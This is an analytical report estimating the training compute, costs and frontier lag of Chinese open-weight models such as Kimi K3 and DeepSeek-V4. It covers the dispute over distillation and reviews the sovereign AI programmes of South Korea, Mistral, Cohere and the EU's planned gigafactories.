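Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched it with 86 times less compute. That comparison overstates K2.5's efficiency, because xAI relied on scale more than its competitors did. K2.5 used 11 times less compute than GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. The industry's general algorithmic progress over five or six months accounts for less than a twofold reduction in compute.

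The newest Chinese models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The same formula reproduces Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2, Moonshot's July 2025 model, so it seems to work well for this kind of model. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. If K3 trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

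The low count comes mainly from the mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. Training compute depends on the parameters active for each token, while the amount the model can store depends on all of them. If K3 ran every parameter on every token, training would take about 27 times as much compute. Routers tend to overload a few experts and leave others idle, along with the chips that hold them. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot addresses this by computing each expert's share directly from the spread of router scores. DeepSeek's earlier method adjusted the shares in fixed steps and lagged when the load changed.

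Attention is the other major use of computing power. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. K3 replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with a variant that keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work in those layers grows only in proportion to length. DeepSeek instead compresses the stored record of earlier text. At a million tokens of context, its V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much storage. Most of this saving comes from running the model rather than pretraining it, but it also reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning on long tasks, which consists largely of running the model.

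Moonshot and DeepSeek have also switched to Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting parameters during training. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Muon clearly outperformed the standard algorithm in Moonshot's experiments with the same model size, data and compute.

Moonshot estimates that its changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. If K3 used seven times K2's compute, matching it with K2's methods would have taken about 17 times K2's compute. A gain of 2.5 times in a year is close to the industry's average rate of algorithmic progress, so Moonshot does not seem to have a secret method. It still kept up with the field's progress on a small budget, which is impressive. Its president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026).

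The teams are small by American standards. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 credits roughly 200 people, including data annotators and business staff, so the thousand specialists in the earlier estimate may be more than a follower needs. Models also do some of the work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of kernels, the small programs that run on the chips.

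### What the quoted costs leave out

Reports on these models often cite very low training costs. The widely repeated figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 from November 2025, is $4.6 million, which entropytown (2025) repeats only conditionally. The figure is plausible as the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one H100 166 years at 40% utilisation. At the $18,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025, that would cost $3 million. The same calculation for K3 gives about $15 million.

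The $4.6 million excludes salaries, data, failed runs and the research behind the design. Moonshot tested Muon in an earlier model called Moonlight, and its new attention method in another called Kimi Linear, before using either in a flagship model. For K3's reinforcement learning and testing, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers for the model to act in, and it trained nine other models to serve as teachers. Nobody outside the company knows what all of this cost. The multiplier used above for a frontier newcomer, three times the cost of the final run, is probably too low for a company that does this much testing on such small runs.

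DeepSeek has raised billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. That is far less than OpenAI or Anthropic has raised, but about a thousand times the figure in the headlines.

### The dispute over distillation

Some AI observers think the Chinese labs are close only because they copy. In the simple version of distillation, a developer collects the answers of a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains a student model to reproduce them, which takes no more than an account with the teacher's owner. A stronger version requires the teacher's weights. The student writes some text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token x, and training reduces

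Σ p_student(x) × log( p_student(x) / p_teacher(x) )

This sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. DeepSeek used this process to make DeepSeek-V4, training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, then distilling them into one. Moonshot used its nine teachers for the same purpose. So distillation is an ordinary step in making a model, and the dispute is about using someone else's model as the teacher.

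Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges "to illicitly extract Claude's capabilities", Axios reports. That is very little pretraining data. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about a quarter of one percent of what V4-Pro trained on, split among three companies. The exchanges could have a much larger effect on later training, where developers use far less data and good worked examples from a stronger model are valuable.

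Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said of K3 that he did not think "its performance can be explained away by distillation". His remark is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. Lambert agrees that distillation contributed at most a small amount. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and a distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from, so the result is only suggestive. The decisive experiment would be to retrain K3 without any outputs from American models, which only Moonshot could do. Distillation probably saved the Chinese labs some months of work on the later training stages, but they had to design their architectures and run their pretraining themselves.

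American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent.

### What a middle power could copy

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it is short of chips only compared with the United States. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and probably no middle power directs anything close to that. At 40% utilisation, K3's pretraining would need about 3,300 H100s for three months, or roughly 10,000 at the lower efficiency of Korea's A.X K1. Several countries could buy enough chips for that final run, but the experiments used to decide what to train are harder to pay for. Chinese labs have been able to spend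 a large share of their computing power on experiments because they had fewer customers than the American labs. That is changing. After K3 came out, Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop taking new subscribers.

Unlike China, American allies can legally buy Nvidia's best chips, as long as Washington allows it. Moonshot ran some of K3's tests on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers will not fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

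Methods spread easily between labs. DeepSeek adopted Muon after Moonshot had used it at scale, K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, and K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, replaced that with DeepSeek's newer sparse attention, according to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). A team in Seoul or Paris can read the same reports and download Moonshot's training software, but not K3's training data. Moonshot described how it collected the data but did not release it, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

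Experience is even harder to copy. Moonshot released K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 in the year before K3, while a national lab that trains one large model per funding round gets much less practice. Money does not reliably replace that experience. Lambert's July ranking of labs by their best model put Moonshot third, ahead of the better-funded Meta and Google DeepMind.

Access to stronger models is the most awkward part for a middle power to copy. A democratic government can hardly pay for thousands of fake accounts, and if American labs get better at blocking them, everyone will learn less from American models. But a middle power could use a Chinese open-weight model as the teacher, if the licence allows it, and having the weights would let it use the stronger form of distillation. Its model would then probably be some months further behind the frontier than the Chinese one.

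### Downloading a model instead

A country that can copy from K3 can also use it directly. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fit in the memory of about ten H200 chips, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for reasonable speed. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, 64 H100-equivalents cost about $1.2 million a year. For that, a ministry can run a model three to five months behind the frontier on public tests, on machines it controls, without a large training run.

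Adapting the model also takes little computing power. The most common shortcut, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each of many weight matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million parameters, while a rank-32 addition consists of two 4,000 by 32 matrices with 256,000 parameters in total, or 1.6% as many. Larger teams can retrain all the parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes doing this with the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei machines, so even full retraining does not require Nvidia hardware.

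Most governments with model projects already adapt existing models, because they consider training a competitive one from scratch unrealistic. Three-fifths of the foreign base models they use are American, according to CNAS, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen. These projects are further behind the frontier than they need to be. The Emirati K2-Think, released in September 2025, was built on Qwen 2.5, which was then about a year old. To stay as close to the frontier as open-weight models allow, a programme would have to change its base model two or three times a year and repeat its fine-tuning each time, which suits a permanent team better than a one-off grant.

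The June order could not have affected a downloaded copy of K3, but the country still depends on the developer for the next model. Lambert thinks Chinese labs opened their models for practical reasons, to win users and attention abroad, and those reasons could weaken as their paid services grow. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its paid service in October and promised to release the weights later. In July, however, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, and Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed, announced that it would release the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8.

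The US government could also interfere with the use of Chinese models. Lambert quotes an Axios report that the White House considered an order requiring American companies to guarantee the security of any Chinese model they host and accept liability for breaches. This would affect any government that runs Kimi on an American cloud. A government that runs Kimi on its own machines would still be unable to inspect the training data, and the model would retain any political slant its developer gave it.

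If new open-weight releases stopped, a country could keep using the model it had downloaded, but it would fall about one more month behind the frontier each month, less whatever fine-tuning recovered. A country three months behind at the cutoff would be about 15 months behind a year later, unless it had a team that could pretrain a successor.

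## South Korea: a national contest with a stated target

South Korea has been trying to build teams that can pretrain a successor. In June 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest among domestic developers with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry has since published detailed scores for the entrants, which makes Korea the best-measured case among the middle powers.

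### How the contest works

In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the cloud arm of the search company Naver, the game developer NC's AI company and the start-up Upstage. It planned to evaluate them about every six months, drop the weakest and concentrate the state's chips on the rest until two remained.

Each evaluation awards up to 100 points: 40 for benchmarks, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts, and 25 from people who try out services built on the models. LG scored highest in the first evaluation, in January 2026, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry dropped NC AI and disqualified Naver for breaking the originality rule.

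That rule requires a team to train its model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process. The model must also be free of any outside licence that could restrict its use. Open-source tools are allowed. Naver had used open-source encoders, which turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process, and kept their trained weights. The licences permitted this, but the ministry held that a team must reset the weights of any open component and retrain it on its own data.

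The rule bars teams from starting with someone else's open-weight model, which would be the cheapest way to get a good score. A team that passes has therefore shown that it can pretrain a model. But the rule is an odd fit with the 95% target, because a ministry that cared only about the score would have let the teams build on Qwen or Kimi.

The two exits left three teams instead of the planned four, so the ministry reopened one place. Motif Technologies, a small start-up, won it in February 2026.

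### Chips, money and training compute

In the current, third round, each of the three teams will get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or 3,000 in total. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* gives the figure per team and puts the rent at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, or 120 billion won overall. The subheading of Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) could be read as saying that the three teams will share 1,000 chips.

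The price supports the reading that each team gets 1,000 B200s. The rent would then be about $30,000 per chip for a round of about six months. A B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so at OpenAI's 2025 rate of $18,000 a year per H100-equivalent, $30,000 would rent one for eight or nine months. If the three teams shared 1,000 chips, the government would be paying more than four times OpenAI's rate.

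Each team has about 2,300 H100-equivalents, up from roughly 1,800 in the second round, when each had 768 chips. Total spending on the contest was 200 billion won, or about $150 million, as of September, according to the headline of 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026).

The best-documented model is A.X K1, SK Telecom's first-round entry. Its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the estimate given earlier. SK Telecom (2025) presents it as a "teacher model" from which the company and its partners can distil smaller ones. The consortium behind it has eight members, including the chip designer Rebellions, the game company Krafton and two universities. The second-round entries included SK Telecom's successor model, A.X K2, as well as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 and Upstage's Solar Open 2.

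Motif 3 is the most interesting entry technically. Motif trained it from scratch in about six months. It has 314 billion parameters and uses 13.2 billion of them on each token, well under half as many as A.X K1. If Motif had the standard 768 chips for those six months (15.8 million seconds), and ran them at the 20–30% utilisation estimated for A.X K1, the chips could have performed

768 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 15.8 × 10⁶ × (0.2 to 0.3) ≈ 5 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

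This is a ceiling for everything Motif did on government chips, including experiments and reinforcement learning. Estimating pretraining compute from the model's size and token count gives a lower figure. Motif's token count is unknown. With 10 trillion tokens, as for A.X K1, pretraining would have needed 6 × 13.2 billion × 10 trillion, or 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would have needed 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any count in that range would leave at least half of the allotment for other work.

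The same ceiling applies to Upstage and LG if they relied on the state's chips. SK Telecom's ceiling could be higher because it also has its own large cluster, Haein, which hosts work for the national project. These runs are several hundred times smaller than the reference figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model.

### The August 2026 evaluation

The second evaluation replaced most of the first round's benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, worth 25 points. A set of Korean tests from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), covering mathematics, Korean, safety and other areas, was worth 15. On 18 August the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG had advanced and Motif had not. Nine days later, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed, the ministry released every score. Kim (2026) reports them in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases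 Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Team | Artificial Analysis (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up CEOs (15) | Public (10) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

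Motif won the international benchmark easily and came last in everything else. Most of its deficit came from user ratings. The 49 start-up chief executives gave it an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for SK Telecom, and the 185 members of the public gave it 2.9, compared with 3.8. They were rating websites that the teams had built on their models, so a small company could lose points mainly because its website was clumsy. Motif also objected that people who know which company made a product tend to favour famous names. Both explanations are plausible, but Motif 3 may also be less pleasant to use than its benchmark score implies, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

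Some in the Korean industry suspected one of the teams of training towards the index's weakest items. When the ministry asked the agency responsible for the assessment, the agency said there was no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). This rules out the crude form of gaming, but a team can still choose its training tasks with a public index in mind, as Chinese and American developers presumably do.

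The totals are a poor measure of distance from the frontier. LG's total fell from 90.2 to 69.0 between rounds mainly because the tests changed. The ministry resets the criteria every six months to follow what it calls a moving target. The raw index scores are more useful, and Motif's was 47.4 out of 100.

### From points to months

The ministry compared Motif's score of 47 with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus, 62 for Claude Fable 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). That puts Korea's best model at 75% of the frontier. The ministry said a model would have needed more than 57 points to meet the 95% target. Since 57 is 95% of 60, the ministry apparently used a frontier score slightly below the three it listed; 95% of 63 is about 60. Kimi K3, which scored 57.1 in July, would have narrowly passed the 57-point threshold but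 not the 60-point one.

Turning the gap into a lag requires the date when the best model stood at 47. Artificial Analysis complicates this by replacing the tests in its index, so that a score from last winter is on a different scale from one in August. When it rebuilt the index in January 2026, the best models scored about 50. It changed the tests again in June. The lag therefore depends on J, the score that January's best models would have got on the August tests. If the frontier rose at a steady rate over the 7.3 months in between, then for a model with score S:

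rate = (63 − J) / 7.3 points a month

lag = (63 − S) / rate

If the June change made no difference, J is 50. The frontier then rose 1.8 points a month and passed 47 in mid-November 2025, about nine months before Motif's result. But new tests are usually harder, and the January rebuild cut the leaders' scores sharply. If the June change took ten points off, J is 40, and the frontier rose 3.2 points a month and passed 47 in mid-March, five months before Motif's result.

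| Model | Index score | Share of the best | Lag if J = 50 | Lag if J = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif 3 | 47.4 | 75% | 9 months | 5 months |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37.4 | 59% | 14 months | 8 months |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35.0 | 56% | 16 months | 9 months |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 31.0 | 49% | 18 months | 10 months |

A reasonable middle estimate of the lag is seven months for Motif 3 and about a year for the three teams that the government still supports. The lower rows are less certain because they extend a straight line back into 2025, well before the January reading. All four figures probably understate the lag somewhat, as public tests also do for Chinese models.

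By the same arithmetic, a gap of three points corresponds to one to two months, so the original target of "95% of the best" required staying closer to the American labs than China's best developers have managed on average. The officials who chose the number in 2025 probably did not have that in mind.

More compute for the final training run would help the Korean teams, but it probably isn't the main thing they lack. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to Grok 4 with only about twice A.X K1's training compute. The Korean teams had fewer chips for experiments and much less practice, having trained roughly one flagship model per round. Motif, a newcomer with half a year and fewer than 800 chips, beat three better-known teams on the index by ten points or more, which suggests that the choice of team and training recipe still matters a lot at this scale.

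### From a contest to a single large project

On the day of the August result, the ministry called the gap with the frontier significant and said it was considering giving its limited stock of chips to one developer instead of several. By October it had a plan for a separate frontier AI project, described in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity, about 23 times what it had spent on the contest, and private investors would have to match it.

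Korea has replaced its target of being one or two months behind the frontier with that of being a fast follower, which aims to stay a short, steady time behind. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, explained why to reporters on 2 October (안 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He said that support on the scale of 1,000 GPUs per team could not keep up with frontier models, and that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that the money was enough to aim for a model close to China's best open ones. If Korea drew level with the Chinese labs, it would be three to five months behind the frontier on public tests.

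Most of the money is for hardware. The September budget proposal allots 3.85 trillion won to 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after the B200 (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). That is about $285,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers and networking too. By Nvidia's early specification, each chip matches about eight H100s in 8-bit training, so the cluster would equal around 80,000 H100s.

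A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation. At the 10–15% of 8-bit peak speed that A.X K1 seems to have achieved, the same run would take 16 to 24 months, which is too long to be worth starting. Whether Korea can train a model the size of a 2026 frontier model therefore depends heavily on how well its engineers run a cluster more than thirty times larger than any the state has given a team in the contest. If the chips arrive in the second half of 2027, even a good run would finish in 2028, and the leading labs will have moved on to newer models by then.

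The proposal also sets aside 800 billion won for about one trillion tokens of high-quality data, or roughly $600 per million tokens. That price is reasonable for material written or checked by specialists but far too high for web text. One trillion tokens is a tenth of what A.X K1 was pretrained on, so the data is presumably meant for the later training stages, where the Chinese labs have done much of their catching up.

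The smallest share of the budget, 25 billion won ($18.5 million), goes to a programme for frontier AI talent. That is enough to pay about 14 people at Anthropic's average pay. Total spending on staff will be higher because the participating companies will pay their own researchers, but the budget does little to bring Koreans home from American labs.

The structure of the project is still unsettled. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the frontier model to the contest's two winners. It dropped the plan because giving 10,000 or more chips to so few companies would look like favouritism, 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The ministry chose an open call for applicants and an equity stake instead. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, put the whole project at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private,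 and asked whether the government would press companies to invest. The ministry had not then decided whether to create a special company, nor had it looked seriously at foreign investment, which would matter if Korea joined a shared project with other middle powers.

Outside experts doubt that both programmes can survive. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who said that companies and public bodies would use the frontier model once it existed, leaving little reason to continue the contest. The ministry says the contest will shift towards models for particular industries. This seems a sensible use for models a year behind the frontier, though the contest's winners may well prefer the larger frontier-model project.

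Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry's AI spending was 9.4 trillion won, as 박 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, the same rounded figure as in the proposal. Since that total barely changed, most or all of the 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI probably survived. Some doubt remains because that money was to come through a new Future Response Fund, as 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September, and the parties agreed to cut the fund's spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to 박 (2026) in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

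The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed. It intends to choose the recipients around February 2027 and start the frontier project in March. The contest's third evaluation is also due to determine the last two teams around February. Each finalist can either join the frontier project or continue working on industry models with 1,000 chips of its own.

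## Europe and Canada: Mistral, Cohere and the planned gigafactories

Europe and Canada started with companies already built with private investment, whereas Korea's ministry made its developers compete for public chips. Governments treat these companies as national assets, buying from them and sometimes taking small stakes, but leave technical decisions to their managers. The European Union has concentrated on computing power and is inviting bids to build as many as seven very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories.

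### Mistral's money and chips

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion ($3.4 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the other investors include Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

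That is a large sum for Europe, but it would cover only about one month of Anthropic's computing spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It is also slightly less than the $3.6 billion estimated earlier for the computing behind one frontier model, which excludes salaries.

Mistral owns chips as well as renting them out. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). The price of about $60,000 per chip suggests that they are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip of the kind Mistral uses for training performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second, 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the purchase would equal about 34,500 H100s. Each Korean team has about a fifteenth of that, and Anthropic had about 35 times as much at the end of 2025.

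In July Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal gives Mistral income to pay for its chips but leaves its researchers fewer of them for training.

No government owns or directs these machines, so they are national compute only in a loose sense. But a French company decides what runs on them, which gives France an advantage it would not get from a rented American cluster.

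### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's largest model is Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, which it previewed on 6 October 2026. It has one trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. Mistral trained it from scratch over roughly two months, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, as Franzen reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (2026). Over 60 days (5.2 million seconds), those chips running at full speed would have performed

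4,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is 4 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation, and 1 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ at the 10–15% of 8-bit peak speed that A.X K1 seems to have achieved.

The model's size supports the lower figures. Large 4 has as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so if it also trained on 33 trillion tokens, pretraining needed about 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 140 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the forum author assumed for a 2026 frontier model. A reasonable estimate is 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is similar to or somewhat less than Kimi K3's pretraining, and 50 to 100 times less than the reference figure for a frontier run.

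Mistral is scaling up quickly from a small base. Mistral says it trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 H200 chips. It released the model in December 2025. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so the training cluster grew from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents in ten months, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips roughly doubled.

Mistral described the preview of Mistral Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models and well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. When it published the weights in late October, it also claimed the lead among open models in coding and defensive security. LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged the preview close to the big Chinese models but unable to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and called the cost of running it its biggest flaw.

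These are rankings rather than scores on a common index, so the lag has to be inferred from the comparison with China. If Large 4 is one or two months behind the Chinese labs, which are three to five months behind the frontier on public tests, it is four to seven months behind the frontier. That would put Mistral level with or slightly ahead of Korea's Motif 3, and well ahead of the three teams that the Korean government still supports. The estimate depends on a press assessment from launch day, and independent testing could change it by several months.

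The release also shows how the June order changed the market. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. As with Kimi K3, customers can keep running a downloaded copy, within the terms of Mistral's licence. Before publishing the weights, Mistral gave developers, security specialists and government authorities about three weeks to test the model, a mild version of the caution that American labs show with their strongest systems.

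### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models to companies and governments that want to run them on their own servers. It does not try to lead general benchmarks. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025, a third of Mistral's valuation a year later.

Canada's finance department announced in December 2024 that it would give Cohere up to C$240 million, about US$170 million, to buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. At the $18,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025, the full amount would rent about 9,400 of them for one year. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This is about a quarter of the computing power needed for one 2026 frontier training run, and it assumes Cohere uses none for experiments or serving customers. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, operates the data centre,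 which leaves Cohere's computing more exposed to American law than Mistral's.

Cohere's Command A, released in March 2025, is a dense model that uses all of its 111 billion parameters on every token. If Cohere trained it on 10 trillion tokens, as SK Telecom's consortium did with A.X K1, pretraining took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The token count is a guess. Cohere said Command A matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, then ten months old, on business tasks. Other developers had by then moved on to models trained to reason at length, so a broader comparison would have shown a longer lag. Cohere's selling point was that Command A ran on two chips, which a hospital or a ministry may value more than a few months of progress.

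In 2026 Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that German politicians had once presented as the country's answer to OpenAI. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha had announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by German companies including Bosch and the Schwarz Group, owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The models it published in August 2024 had seven billion parameters, and the company turned to helping public bodies and manufacturers use AI models from any developer.

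Aleph Alpha's retreat shows the risk for any government that relies on a private champion. The company had political support, German customers and more money than Motif has had, but training large models was a poor use of its investors' money, and they were free to stop. The purchase of Aleph Alpha gives Cohere a base in Germany, but Germany no longer has its own general-purpose language-model company with ambitions near the frontier. There is also a proposal to merge Cohere and Mistral.

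### Europe's public supercomputers

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC has deployed 12 machines and runs 19 "AI factories", centres attached to supercomputers that give start-ups and small companies computing time and free technical support. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

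JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. A team using the whole machine for 90 days at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten times what Large 4 took. No team gets the whole machine for that long, because researchers apply for a share of the time and EuroHPC divides it among many projects, most of them in fields such as climate science and physics. But a tenth of JUPITER for three months would be enough to pretrain a model like Large 4, so Europe's shortage of chips limits experiments and frontier-sized runs more than it limits a single run of Mistral's size.

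### The gigafactory plan

In December 2025 the Commission was planning five gigafactories, and signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank to help finance them, as Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality* describes. The plan had grown to seven by 30 July 2026, when EuroHPC opened the call for bids. Press reports gave at least 100,000 chips for each site, but that is the target for only the three largest. The call has two lots, and Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* sets out their terms:

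| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Countries taking part | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Chips per site, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips per site, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

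If EuroHPC fills every place, the sites will hold 220,000 chips after the first phase and 600,000 after the second. The EU would contribute €1 billion to the first phase and €4 billion to the second. Member states are expected to match this, which would bring public funding to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more.

Very little of this is secured. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's only firm commitment is around €1 billion. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet agreed. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time rather than pay directly for construction, and the winning companies can show that promise to lenders. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow, but investors still have to believe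 that the companies can sell the remaining time.

The budget also looks small for the number of chips. Spread over 600,000 chips, €30 billion is about $57,000 per chip. That is roughly what Mistral paid per chip in March, and it leaves nothing for buildings and power supply. At the $285,000 that Korea has budgeted for each Vera Rubin chip, 600,000 chips would cost about $170 billion. Unless prices fall a lot, the sites will have to use Blackwell-class chips, install fewer chips than planned, or raise several times as much private money.

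EuroHPC first set the deadline for bids at 12 November. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is weak evidence of low demand, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts usually submit late. The next delay is more informative because its purpose was to let member states finish their budget procedures and commit their money. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027. The Lot 2 deadline stayed at 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

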